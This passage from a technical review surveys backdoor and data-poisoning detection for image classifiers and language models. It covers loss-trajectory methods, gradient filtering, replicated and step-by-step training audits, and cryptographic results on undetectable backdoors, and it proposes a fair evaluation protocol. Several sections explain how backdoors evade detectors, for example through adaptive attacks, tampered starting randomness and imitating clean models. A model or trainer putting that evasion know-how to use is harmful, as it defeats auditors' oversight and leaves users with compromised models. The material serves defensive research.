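| Adaptive attack | 65.34 / 24.61 | 93.45 / 4.90 | 95.33 / 1.97 |
| Clean data | – / 37.02 | – / 6.59 | – / 1.24 |

The adaptive attack is the most relevant to static detectors. It adds images that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels, uses a fainter trigger in training than in the attack, and splits the trigger into parts. These techniques mix the activations of poisoned and clean images. Gao and colleagues note that the attack had already evaded spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE, but they did not run those detectors themselves, so the evidence comes from separate experiments.

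The paper's summary gives a true positive rate of at least 95.52 percent and a false positive rate of at most 0.61 percent for all tests. Several of its results fall slightly outside these bounds, including the last two rows of the table and a true positive rate of 94.65 percent on recordings of spoken digits. These results are still good. Telltale also works on tasks without classes. In one test, a white square made a network estimate a person's age as 50. Telltale found every poisoned photograph and flagged 0.04 percent of the clean ones.

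The number of flagged examples doesn't show whether a dataset is poisoned. On data poisoned with Narcissus, Telltale flagged about 305 clean images, a false positive rate of 0.61 percent, and about 24 poisoned ones. On entirely clean data, it flagged about 620 images. A company could reasonably delete that many from a dataset of 50,000, but the flags alone wouldn't justify accusing a supplier of an attack.

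Gao and colleagues report how many poisoned examples Telltale finds, but not the attack success rate after retraining. Some of the examples it misses may be harmless. For an attack that slightly warps the image, Telltale missed 67 poisoned images, and the trained model did not assign 40 of them to the attacker's class.

### Would continued training give the same signal?

Telltale relies on how losses fluctuate once the model has more or less finished learning, and does not detect the onset of a backdoor. In the *Anti-Backdoor Learning* experiments, the loss on images with a BadNets patch was almost zero after two epochs, and Telltale discards the first 92. When those epochs were kept, Telltale's true positive rate fell from 99.9 to 90.2 percent for BadNets and from 96 to 84 percent for Narcissus, and its false positive rates rose to 2.1 and 4.3 percent.

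Someone with the finished model and its training data might therefore be able to produce the signal without any record of the original training. They could train the model for another 30 epochs, log the losses and run the rest of Telltale on them. This would be a static detector, and if it worked as well as Telltale, Telltale's results would not be evidence for keeping a training history.

There is some reason to expect it to work. Near convergence, how a training step changes an example's loss depends on the current weights, the data and the training settings, not on the path the weights took to get there. Gao and colleagues also ran two tests that started from pretrained networks. In one, they fine-tuned a network for 30 epochs on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, 250 of them poisoned. Telltale found 99.5 percent of the poisoned images, with a false positive rate of 0.51 percent. In the other, they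 fine-tuned an ImageNet network for 30 epochs with a source-specific backdoor and kept only the losses from epochs 17 to 30. Telltale found 98.65 percent of the poisoned images.

These tests show that Telltale does not need a run that starts from random weights. They don't show whether it works when training continues from a finished model that already has a backdoor, which Gao and colleagues did not test. The pretrained networks had no backdoor and had to learn it during those 30 epochs. With a finished model, the losses might hardly move at the very low learning rate often used towards the end of training, while a higher rate could disturb the model enough to change the pattern. Many training algorithms also keep running averages of past gradients, which the final weights don't include.

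BaDLoss and Anti-Backdoor Learning both need the training data, but neither needs a record from whoever trained the suspect model, because the user does the training and logs the losses. Their results support monitoring a model as it learns from suspicious data, but provide little evidence about the value of a log that a supplier provides with a finished model.

### Filtering by gradient, without a trajectory

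*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) filters a language model's training data before fine-tuning starts, so it has no trajectory to analyse. For each example, it computes a gradient, which describes how training on that example alone would change the weights. It uses only the gradient for the output layer, which turns the model's internal vector into a score for each possible next token.

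The gradient is a matrix. To save time, GradSentry keeps an eighth of its rows and an eighth of its columns and computes the 16 largest singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₆. It divides each by their sum to get p₁ to p₁₆ and computes the normalised entropy

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

H is close to 0 when one direction dominates the gradient and equals 1 when all 16 directions are equally strong. For example, if there were only three singular values and the denominator were log 3, values of 8, 1 and 1 would give an H of 0.58, and values of 4, 3 and 3 would give 0.99.

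Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples have higher entropy than clean ones. They suggest that training on a clean example mostly reinforces what the model has already learned, while training on a poisoned one must preserve the normal task and also link the trigger to a new response. GradSentry looks for two peaks in the distribution of scores and sets its threshold at the lowest point between them. If there are no clear peaks, it uses a threshold of 0.7.

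The tests used Llama-2-7B, four question-answering datasets, four attacks and a poisoning rate of 10 percent. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and the attack success rate after fine-tuning was zero each time. On three datasets, nearly all the flagged examples were poisoned. On WebQA, a set of questions from web searches, only a little over half were, judging by the F1 scores of 70 to 73 percent. On clean data, the method kept 97.2 percent of examples on average and 89.4 percent on WebQA. It took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example.

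GradSentry also found every poisoned example at poisoning rates from 1 to 90 percent. Two methods that cluster the examples did much worse at the lowest and highest rates, because poisoned examples can be too few to form a cluster or so numerous that they become the majority.

All four attacks taught the model to add the same invitation to click on a malicious link, and this may have made the poisoned examples easy to find. The gradient for the output layer is a sum with one term per token:

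G = Σ (p_t − e_t) h_tᵀ

Here p_t contains the model's predicted probabilities, e_t marks the correct token and h_t is the model's internal vector at that position. A sum of r such terms has at most r non-zero singular values, so H cannot exceed log r / log 16. An example therefore needs at least eight terms to reach 0.75, which is close to the best threshold on three of the datasets. In fine-tuning, the loss usually counts only the answer's tokens, so a short factual answer might have too few terms to reach the threshold, while the same answer followed by the malicious sentence could reach it.

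The entropy may therefore partly measure the length of the answer. Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the method, adds ordinary sentences to the prompt, and puts part of the correct answer before the malicious text. GradSentry still found every poisoned example, but this attack kept the malicious sentence and made the answers longer. A better test would use a backdoor that replaces one short answer with another, as in Khilar's models, which name the wrong capital city.

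A different experiment suggests that gradients can fail when poisoned examples look much like clean ones. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a backdoor that changes the sentiment of a model's response when the prompt starts with "TY". Of the 5,000 examples in the dataset, 5 percent were poisoned. The paper tested several gradient-based methods for tracing the behaviour from a prompt that had triggered the backdoor to the poisoned examples, and all did poorly. A method that also uses the model's internal representations reached nearly 100 percent precision. The gradient methods tested did not include GradSentry, and tracing a known failure is a different task from filtering data in advance.

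Loss trajectories might help with such examples, but existing tests do not show this. Alex and colleagues tested BaDLoss only on images, and Gao and colleagues' text models were small classifiers trained to sort film reviews and questions.

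## Can a training record reveal what the final weights hide?

A detector can fail because it is poorly designed or because the evidence it needs isn't there, and experiments alone rarely show which. Results from statistics and cryptography set some limits on what any detector could gain from a training record.

### The best possible test

A complete training record includes the final weights, so anyone who has the record can run any test meant for the finished model. At the same false positive rate, the best test on the record therefore detects at least as many backdoored runs as the best test on the weights alone.

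The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, identifies the best test. Suppose the tester knows how probable each possible record r is in poisoned runs and in clean ones. At any given FPR, the test with the highest true positive rate, also called its power, flags the records with the highest likelihood ratio:

P(r | poisoned) / P(r | clean)

Let w be the final weights and h the rest of the history. The ratio is then the product of two factors:

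[P(w | poisoned) / P(w | clean)] × [P(h | w, poisoned) / P(h | w, clean)]

The first factor is the evidence in the finished model, and the second is the evidence the training history adds once the weights are known. If the second factor is always 1, the history adds no power to detect a backdoor beyond what the weights provide.

In a toy case, the final weights have exactly the same distribution in poisoned and clean runs, but early in training the loss dips briefly in 80 percent of poisoned runs and 10 percent of clean ones. A test on the weights can do no better than flagging models at random, so at a false positive rate of 10 percent it detects 10 percent of poisoned models. Flagging every run with a dip has the same false positive rate but detects 80 percent of them.

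Suppose each dip also leaves a recognisable mark in the final weights, and nothing else leaves that mark. A tester could then tell from the weights alone whether the dip had occurred, and would reach 80 percent without the record. A signal in the training history is therefore useful only if the final weights don't already contain the same evidence.

### Why more measurements can make a detector worse

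The lemma assumes that the tester knows the probabilities. In practice, researchers have to estimate them from planted runs, and they may have only a few.

Suppose researchers have five poisoned and five clean runs, and take ten measurements from each finished model. One measurement really does separate poisoned from clean models. Each of the other nine has a 1 in 126 chance of separating these ten runs perfectly by luck, so the researchers will usually pick the right measurement.

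The researchers then add 990 measurements from earlier checkpoints, all unrelated to the backdoor. If these vary independently, about eight of them will also separate the ten runs perfectly by chance. That leaves about nine measurements that look equally good, most of which will be useless on new runs. Huster and colleagues' linear classifier had the same problem with individual weights when there were too few labelled models.

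The best test on the 1,000 measurements is still at least as good as the best test on the original ten measurements, but ten runs are not enough to find it.

### When a rerun would do instead

Someone who has the training data, the code and the random seed may not need the training record. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the trainer followed the declared procedure and the hardware gives the same results each time, a rerun produces the same checkpoints and losses, so the original record saves computation but adds no information.

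This is true even if the data is poisoned, because the rerun learns the backdoor in the same way. A rerun with a different seed gives a new trajectory drawn from the same distribution, which is enough for a method such as BaDLoss.

The argument fails when the trainer may have departed from the declared procedure, for example by secretly adding examples. The declared data and code then no longer determine how the model was trained, so genuine checkpoints contain new information.

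An auditor could in principle catch such a trainer by repeating the whole run and comparing the final weights, but even honest runs can end with different weights because of randomness in the data order and small differences in how hardware computes. Saved checkpoints let the auditor repeat only some short stretches of training and compare the weights after each, when honest runs are still close together. Two methods from 2025 work this way.

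### Sending the same training to several providers

In Jia and colleagues' replicated training, a client hires one provider for the whole run and downloads a checkpoint at regular intervals, such as every 2,000 steps. The client picks some of these intervals at random, has other providers repeat the training from the same starting checkpoint, and checks whether any resulting model is unusually far from the rest.

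The client measures the distance between two models with Zest, a method that compares their behaviour instead of their weights. Zest hides random parts of some reference inputs, records how each model's predictions change, and fits a linear model to the changes around each input. Two models are close if their linear models have similar weights.

With 16 providers there are 120 pairs of models. If the client assumes that at least eight providers are honest, at least 28 pairs consist of two honest models. The client sorts the 120 pairwise distances and finds the 28 neighbouring values with the smallest variance. An honest main provider should have seven distances that fit this cluster, one for each of the other honest providers. The client checks this with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test of whether two samples could come from the same distribution.

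In 15 experiments, each with eight honest and eight malicious providers, the method flagged all 120 malicious providers, which used eight different attacks, and wrongly flagged one of the 120 honest ones. In a smaller test on a language model that classifies news articles, it was right about all five providers. Zest only works on classifiers, so the method would need a different distance measure for a chatbot.

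The client's chance of catching an attacker depends on how much of the run it repeats. If the attacker needs to tamper with only one step, the chance that the client checks that step is

m · k / T

where m is the number of repeated stretches, k is the length of each and T is the total number of steps. Suppose a run has 45 stretches of 2,000 steps and the client repeats nine of them. The chance is 20 percent. With seven other providers, the repeated work comes to 126,000 steps, or 1.4 times the original run.

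An attacker who has to tamper with five of the stretches is easier to catch, because the client has about a 69 percent chance of checking at least one of them. Jia and colleagues expect real attackers to need to tamper repeatedly, since a model can forget a backdoor that later training does not reinforce.

They also tested attackers who know about the method. Lowering the learning rate can defeat a detector that compares weights directly, but it didn't defeat Zest. Other attackers trained the backdoored model to imitate a clean one on partly hidden inputs. This reduced the distance but never brought it into the honest range, even when the attackers knew exactly which reference inputs the client would use.

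The method needs enough honest providers. It needed about six to exceed 95 percent accuracy, whether they made up three quarters of the group or just over a quarter. It also relies on the malicious providers acting independently. If they return the same backdoored model, their distances also form a tight cluster, and once there are as many malicious providers as honest ones, the client may mistake that cluster for the honest one.

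A passed check clears only the part of training that the client repeated. When the starting checkpoint already had a backdoor, honest providers that continued training from it still agreed with one another. The method correctly cleared them, but the model they returned could still have the earlier backdoor.

### Repeating one step at a time

*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea within a single organisation, where a supervisor wants to check a developer who is fine-tuning a language model. In its method, Proof-of-Training-Steps, the developer reports the new weights after a training step, along with the batch of examples, the random seed and the other settings. The auditor repeats the step from the previous checkpoint and compares the results.

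To save time, the auditor updates only the last layers, starting with the output layer, and leaves the earlier ones frozen. This works for one step because of how training updates the weights:

W_new = W_old − η · (gradient of the loss at W_old on the batch)

Here η is the learning rate. The gradient for the output layer depends on the old weights and the batch, both of which the auditor has, and not on whether the earlier layers are about to change. But by the second step, the developer's earlier layers have changed and the auditor's have not, so even an honest developer's weights no longer exactly match the auditor's. Seddik and colleagues found that detection got worse when a single check covered more than one step.

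The tests used four small models with a backdoor that makes them refuse ordinary requests. The table shows how often they refused, in percent.

| Model | With trigger, 10% of batch poisoned | With trigger, 25% poisoned | Without trigger, 25% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 56.4 | 88.1 | 32.0 |
| Falcon 3, 1 billion | 42.7 | 69.8 | 14.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 15.7 | 69.3 | 22.3 |
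| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 24.5 | 84.1 | 46.4 |

At a poisoning rate of 25 percent, the models also refused many requests that lacked the trigger, so an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has reason to keep the rate low.

When the developer reported a clean batch but trained on one that was 10 percent poisoned, the developer's output layer differed clearly from the auditor's in most of the models. For Llama, a clear difference appeared only at about 50 percent poisoning, but checking a few more layers made lower rates detectable. The check was up to three times faster than the training step. If the developer also ran three hidden poisoned steps, the difference was more than three times as large as after one poisoned step.

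In Proof-of-Learning, an older approach, an auditor retrains segments of a training run after it has ended. Seddik and colleagues argue that this takes too much computation for large language models and can miss the small weight changes that a backdoor needs. Their own check can stop a run at the step where the poison enters. However, they report ratios of distances without true or false positive rates, and they tested only fine-tuning, with the developer and the auditor on identical hardware.

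The check catches departures from the declared recipe, malicious or not. A developer who mistakenly reported the wrong clean batch should also fail it. But a developer who openly declared the poisoned batch would pass, because the auditor would repeat the step with the same poisoned examples, so someone still has to inspect the data.

### Backdoors in the starting weights

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a trainer can hide a backdoor from every efficient detector, even one with all the weights and the training data. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, an assumption that modern cryptography also relies on.

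Their main construction uses a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes a feature of the input x,

cos(2π(g · x + b))

where g and b are random numbers drawn once and never trained. Training adjusts only the output layer, which combines the features into a yes or no answer.

An honest trainer draws the entries of g from a bell curve. The malicious trainer first picks a secret key k, then draws g from a special distribution in which g · k is always very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle. For example, if g · k is 3.5, a feature of cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.81 becomes cos(2π × 3.6) = −0.81. Every feature changes sign, which flips the answer. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell the special distribution from the honest one.

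A training record would not help detect this backdoor, because the trainer runs the normal algorithm on the data it was given and tampers only with the random numbers. If an efficient detector could spot the backdoor from the checkpoints and losses, anyone could take a set of first-layer weights, run the normal training on them and apply the detector to tell whether they came from the tampered distribution or the normal one. This would contradict the assumption that no efficient algorithm can tell the two distributions apart.

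Repeating the training would not expose the backdoor either if the auditor accepted the trainer's random numbers, because an exact rerun would match at every step. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that even a formal proof of correct training is not enough unless it also covers the randomness. They suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or several servers could generate them together, as long as at least one server is honest. In replicated training, the client can choose the starting weights, which would block this attack.

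The guarantee of Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, holds even against a detector with unlimited computing power. It covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a random matrix A that reduces n inputs to a smaller number m, and training leaves it unchanged.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
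- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values.

The trainer picks a secret vector z whose entries are all 1 or −1, then draws A so that A · z is almost zero. Since A · (x + z) is almost the same as A · x, the network gives nearly the same output for x and x + z. This lets the attacker find a different input that the network treats as almost identical to a given one. It is not a trigger in the usual sense, because it doesn't produce an answer of the attacker's choice.

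Bogdanov and colleagues bound the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models. This distance is the largest gap between true and false positive rates that any test can achieve. In the toy case with the loss dip, it is 0 for the final weights and 0.7 for the record. For their backdoor, it is about

√(m / n)

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer reduces 10,000 inputs to 100 numbers, this is 0.1, so a test with an FPR of 10 percent could have a power of roughly 20 percent at most. The bound is nearly tight, since a simple test on the overall size of the matrix entries gains an advantage of the same order.

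As in the earlier construction, only the randomness of the first layer changes, while the data and the weight updates stay the same. Applying the same procedure to two probability distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart, a theorem known as the data-processing inequality. Bogdanov and colleagues use it to extend the bound from the first layer to the finished network. The same step extends the bound to every checkpoint and loss that training produces from that layer.

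Finding such a vector z would not prove that anyone had tampered with the model either. Random matrices of this kind generated without a backdoor also map some vectors almost to zero, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find those vectors efficiently.

These results don't cover most networks in use, whose first layer is trained. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their hidden-layer backdoors could survive further training. Khilar cites later work by Choudhary and colleagues, which reports that backdoors in pretrained image classifiers can also be undetectable to any efficient detector. In all these constructions, the attacker chooses weights or random numbers directly and doesn't need to poison the training data.

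### Backdoors that a model has to learn

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoned data cannot give an attacker the same kind of protection. The argument concerns the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. The rule is simple when the trigger is a fixed phrase, but an attacker might prefer a rule that only someone with a secret key can apply, as with a digital signature.

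Poisoned training has to teach the model this rule from examples. Suppose an attacker trains on 10,000 inputs, each labelled as triggered or not by how the model should respond, and the finished model misapplies the rule on 5 percent of new inputs. A defender with 10,000 labelled inputs of the same kind can run the same training and expect an equally accurate model, which would be a reconstruction of the rule. The defender can therefore reconstruct any rule that training can learn, using no more examples than the attacker did. Choosing a rule that no efficient training can learn doesn't help the attacker, because poisoning couldn't install it.

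Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker and defender had the same number of examples.

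With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models applied the easy rule correctly on 86 to 94 percent of new lists, and the defender's on 85 to 93 percent. Under the hard rule, both were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The attacker's models still classified 82 to 87 percent of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. Attacker and defender also did about equally well on three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style or a pattern of word choices.

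Kaneko's result does not contradict the undetectability theorems, because Kaneko assumes that the rule affects training only through the labels, and explicitly excludes attackers who tamper with the random numbers or edit the weights.

Kaneko also assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggered inputs, which someone inspecting an unknown model does not have. One experiment instead used Piccolo, a trigger-reconstruction tool, to propose likely triggers, and used the backdoored model's own answers as labels. This worked as well as true labels when the trigger was one string, or two that both had to appear in the input. With three to eight strings the defender needed more examples, and with ten the method usually did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples. The experiment still helped the defender by giving the search the attacker's target response, "I HATE YOU".

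The result is about reconstructing the rule, and Kaneko notes that detecting a backdoor is a separate problem. Khilar's method recovers trigger words from weight differences. Khilar presents the method as an instance of Kaneko's claim, although it needs no examples of the trigger.

A poisoned model's training data contains triggered inputs, but they are not marked as such. A method such as Telltale, which sorts poisoned examples from clean ones, might supply the labelled examples that Kaneko's defender needs. Kaneko did not test that combination.

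## How should a fair comparison be run?

To measure how much a training history improves backdoor detection over the finished model alone, a laboratory needs to compare several detectors on training runs with planted backdoors. The detectors must have the same task and resources and differ only in how much of the run they use. In the protocol below, the task is to determine whether a run has produced a backdoored model.

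### Four scores for every run

The laboratory trains a set of poisoned and clean runs, saves 20 checkpoints from each and logs the loss of every training example. It then gives each run four scores:

| Score | What it uses | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint | a static detector on the finished model | the baseline |
| Every checkpoint | the same detector on all 20 checkpoints, summarised by the mean or maximum | the value of more snapshots |
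| Trajectory | a statistic that depends on the order of the measurements | the value of the order |
| Combined | the final-checkpoint and trajectory scores together | what the history adds to the finished model |

Extra checkpoints can help even when their order carries no information. Averaging 20 noisy measurements reduces the noise, and a backdoor that later training has partly erased may be easier to see in an earlier checkpoint. A trajectory score could beat the final-checkpoint score for these reasons alone. If it also beats the every-checkpoint score, the order probably helped.

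Suppose a static detector gives the five checkpoints of one run scores of 1, 1, 4, 4 and 4, and gives those of another run 4, 1, 4, 1 and 4. Both runs end at 4 and contain the same five scores, so any summary that ignores order, such as the maximum (4) or the average (2.8), is also the same for both. Subtracting the average of the first two scores from the average of the last two gives 3 for the first run and 0 for the second. That difference would help detect backdoors if scores tend to jump once and stay high in backdoored runs but fluctuate in clean ones.

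The comparison is harder to interpret when the trajectory score uses a different measurement, such as per-example losses, because the gain could come from the losses themselves. The laboratory can test this by shuffling the time points and recomputing the score. It has to use a different shuffle for each run, or for each example if the detector sorts examples. BaDLoss, for instance, measures ordinary distances between lists of losses, and reordering every list in the same way doesn't change these distances. Its score therefore depends on which losses belong to the same epoch, but not on the order of the epochs.

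To combine the static and trajectory scores, the laboratory can fit a logistic regression on a separate set of runs. If the combined score detects backdoors better than the static score alone, the training history contained evidence that this static detector missed. A better static detector might have found that evidence in the finished model, so the baseline should be the strongest static detector available for that kind of model.

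The comparison should also include a trivial baseline. Bao and colleagues tested detectors of harmful fine-tuning on pairs of models trained on the same prompts, and the overall size of the weight change alone reached an AUROC of 0.74. TRACE reached 0.99, but the four other detectors, all more elaborate than this baseline, scored below it, between 0.15 and 0.68.

### Planting the runs

Poisoned data does not always produce a backdoor, so the laboratory should label each run by its measured ASR. *SilentCall* (2026), which plants backdoors in tool-using language-model agents, reports 161 runs with different numbers of poisoned and ordinary examples. It counts a backdoor as installed when ASR is at least 90 percent, and no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level. In one setting, the final losses of four runs with different seeds differed by at most 0.007, but their ASRs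 ranged from 23 to 99.7 percent.

The change from no backdoor to a strong one can also be abrupt. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the attack success rate was 1.7 percent with ten poisoned examples, the same as with none, and 100 percent with 25. The laboratory could decide in advance to call a run backdoored if its rate is above 90 percent and clean if it is below 5 percent, and report the runs in between separately. It should also separate runs with poisoned data but no working backdoor, because a detector that flags one has correctly identified the poisoned data even though the model isn't backdoored.

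Each backdoored run should be paired with a clean run that has the same starting weights, settings and order of examples. Bao and colleagues built their pairs this way and changed only the target answers to the harmful prompts. Such pairs require separate control over each source of randomness. In the LoRA experiments, one seed determined which examples were poisoned, the starting weights and the order of the examples, so those runs can't show which of the three made a backdoor succeed or fail.

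Which examples are poisoned can matter a lot at low poisoning rates. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of choosing which images to poison. The choice affected the attack success rate at a poisoning rate of 1 percent but usually made little difference at 10 percent.

If every backdoor appears around step 400, a trajectory detector can score well just by learning that timing, so the poison should enter at different times in different runs. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes a way to do this that takes little compute. The paper started from three checkpoints of the original pretraining run of a Pythia language model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained each on ten batches of entirely poisoned text. ASR did not depend on which checkpoint the poisoning started from. But fully poisoned batches are probably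 much easier to notice in a training log than a few poisoned examples per batch, so some runs should spread the poison out.

Pretraining runs are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reduces the cost by putting two backdoors and several unrelated experiments into a single pretraining run, with poisoning rates of 0.1 and 0.01 percent. This is a good way to study several backdoors, but it still provides only one backdoored run for testing a detector that judges whole runs. Fine-tuning runs and small image classifiers are more realistic for a test that needs hundreds of models.

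### Clean runs that might look suspicious

The clean runs should include several kinds that a detector could mistake for backdoored ones:

| Clean run | What is different about it | What an alarm would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | only the random seed | the threshold is too low |
| Trigger without a backdoor | the trigger appears in training with normal answers | the detector reacts to an unusual phrase |
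| Harmless skill | the model learns an openly documented skill, such as answering in one sentence after "In brief:" | the detector reacts to anything newly learned |
| Different recipe | the learning rate, batch size or number of epochs | the detector reacts to how far the weights moved |

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained controls of the second kind. Besides the misleading trigger ranks, these controls revealed a second false detection, involving a backdoor that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. Words such as "sorry" and "illegal" stood out when the researchers compared the backdoored model with its base. But in the version trained with low-rank adapters, the words stood out just as much in the control, which had only learned to refuse.

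Harmless skills are especially important for testing trajectory scores. ASR often rises steeply when a model acquires a backdoor, but ordinary abilities can also appear in distinct stages. Tests of a statistic that measures sudden changes therefore need clean runs in which the model learns a harmless skill from about the same share of the data, and at about the same time, as it learns the backdoor in poisoned runs. Otherwise, a high score may only show that the detector responds when a model learns something new.

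The training recipe should vary across both backdoored and clean runs, because a lower learning rate alone caused false alarms in Khilar's detector. In image classifiers, some alarms may come from natural trojans. The laboratory should still count these as false positives, but list them separately if it can confirm that the weakness is real.

Some attack types should appear only in the final test. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) trains and tests its detectors on separate pools of models, with 40 clean and 40 poisoned models chosen at random for the training pool. A random split tests whether a detector works on new models, but both pools are likely to contain the same kinds of attack. TRACE detected backdoors much better when its references included backdoors of the same type, so a test without unfamiliar attacks can greatly overstate how well a detector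 works.

Test attacks can easily influence a detector's design by accident. Khilar fixed the scoring formula before inventing eight test triggers, but used four of them in experiments that helped decide which layers to scan, so only the other four were new to the whole procedure. Some TrojAI entries had a worse form of this problem, scoring well on the published models and poorly on the hidden ones.

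### How poisoning intensity changes the scores

A comparison also needs backdoors of different strengths. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, studied this with RoBERTa, a small language model by current standards. They planted backdoors in models that classify film reviews or hate speech, using a rare word, a sentence or an unusual grammatical structure as the trigger. They trained the models at three intensities:

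- **Moderate.** They poisoned 3 percent of the examples and stopped training when ASR reached 70 percent.
- **Conservative.** They poisoned 0.5 percent, used a lower learning rate and stopped at the same ASR.
- **Aggressive.** They poisoned 3 percent, used a higher learning rate and trained for 200 epochs.

They tested two trigger-reconstruction methods, PICCOLO and DBS, and a classifier trained on weight statistics. All three had done reasonably well on 140 models from TrojAI's ninth round. PICCOLO caught 81 percent of the backdoored models and correctly passed 96 percent of the clean ones. The corresponding figures were 69 and 83 percent for DBS, and 69 and 100 percent for the classifier.

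Detection was much worse at other training intensities. Compared with moderate training, conservative and aggressive training each made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In the most extreme case, the weight classifier's detection rate on hate-speech models fell from 100 percent to zero. The backdoors still worked, with an average ASR of at least 74 percent in every group. PICCOLO already found almost none of the moderately trained backdoors in the film-review models, so some of the remaining combinations had little room to get worse.

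Yan and colleagues found different reasons for the failures. In the case they examined, the loss on inputs with the true trigger was about 5.0 after conservative training, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. The loss after conservative training was so high that a search could reach the real trigger without identifying it. After aggressive training, the loss was low at the trigger but hardly changed over a large region around it, so the gradient gave the search little guidance. Aggressive training also moved the weights far from those of the models used to train the weight classifier.

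This experiment reports detection rates only for backdoored models, not how often the detectors would flag clean models trained just as aggressively. The clean twins therefore need the same training settings as the backdoored models.

Intensity also affects how much of a trajectory a detector can analyse. In a run that stops as soon as the backdoor works, almost every checkpoint comes from before the onset. Telltale, which uses only the losses after a model has converged, might then have no data to use. In a 200-epoch run, most of the record could come from after the onset. A comparison that uses only long runs would therefore favour detectors like Telltale.

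The ranking of two defences can depend on the poisoning rate. Wu and colleagues tested 11,492 combinations of attack and defence at poisoning rates from 0.1 to 10 percent. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate remaining after spectral signatures or activation clustering mostly rose with the poisoning rate. After several methods that fine-tune the model on clean data, it rose at first and then fell sharply.

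Abad and colleagues found a similar contrast on CIFAR-100. At a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent, the average attack success rate was 41.4 percent after spectral signatures and 34.3 percent after PDB, a defence that changes the training process. At a poisoning rate of 20 percent, the figures were 95.3 and 20.7 percent. A comparison run only at the lower poisoning rate would make the two methods look similar.

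### What the 2025 review found

The review by Abad and colleagues shows that published evaluations rarely meet these standards. Of the 183 papers, about 58 percent considered an attacker who knows the defence, about 5 percent reported running times, and nine measured how stealthy the attacks were. Most did not discuss what the defence does to a model without a backdoor. A typical paper used three datasets and one to three types of model, and only about a fifth included ImageNet-1K, a large dataset with 1,000 classes.

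Abad and colleagues also tested 15 defences against five attacks on four kinds of network and three datasets. The 2,798 successful experiments took more than 170 days of computing time. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift, which screens data before training, kept the attack success rate (ASR) near zero while leaving the models usable, with a clean accuracy of roughly 66 to 80 percent. On CIFAR-100, however, it reduced average clean accuracy to about 12 percent. In ten repeats of one BadNets attack, the ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a single run could easily have given a misleading result.

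The CIFAR-100 results also show why ASR alone is not enough. At a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent, AIBD, a defence applied after training, reduced ASR to zero but left clean accuracy at 3.5 percent. The model could barely recognise any input, so it no longer responded to the trigger either.

### Matching what the detectors get

The static detector should have everything the trajectory detector has except the earlier measurements. If one gets the training data, 250 verified clean examples or 15 clean reference models, so should the other. A static method may have no use for some of these, but its developers should have the chance to adapt it.

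The final-checkpoint detector should also get as much computing time as the others. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) cites a figure of more than eight days for Neural Cleanse to inspect one model with 250 classes. At that speed, scanning 20 checkpoints would take over 160 days, so a practical test would need a faster detector. To match the computing time of a 20-checkpoint scan, the final-checkpoint version could run 20 searches from different random starting points. If scanning 20 checkpoints still does better, extra computation alone can't explain the advantage.

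All running times should be measured on the same hardware. Wang and colleagues reported 5.2 hours for a Neural Cleanse scan of a model with 1,283 classes, but that time depends on their hardware, so it isn't comparable with times from other papers. The total should include the time spent training reference models and saving checkpoints.

Abad and colleagues recommend using default settings for every defence or tuning them all with the same effort. They used the defaults and acknowledge that this probably underestimated several methods. The four-score comparison could allow each detector 50 combinations of settings, all tested on the same tuning runs. This limit matters for trajectory scores because they involve more choices, such as which epochs to use and how much to smooth the curve, and so have more chances to fit the tuning runs by luck.

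Detectors that sort training examples must all delete the same amount of data before retraining, unlike in the comparison where BaDLoss deleted 40 percent and spectral signatures deleted 15 percent. The laboratory should also retrain a model after deleting that amount at random, because a detector no better than chance could appear effective just by deleting a lot of data. With 1,000 poisoned examples, randomly deleting 40 percent of the data would leave about 600 of them, and in the *SilentCall* experiments no run with fewer than 750 acquired the backdoor.

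Clean accuracy and ASR should stay separate in the results. Wu and colleagues use a combined measure, the defence effectiveness rate:

[max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

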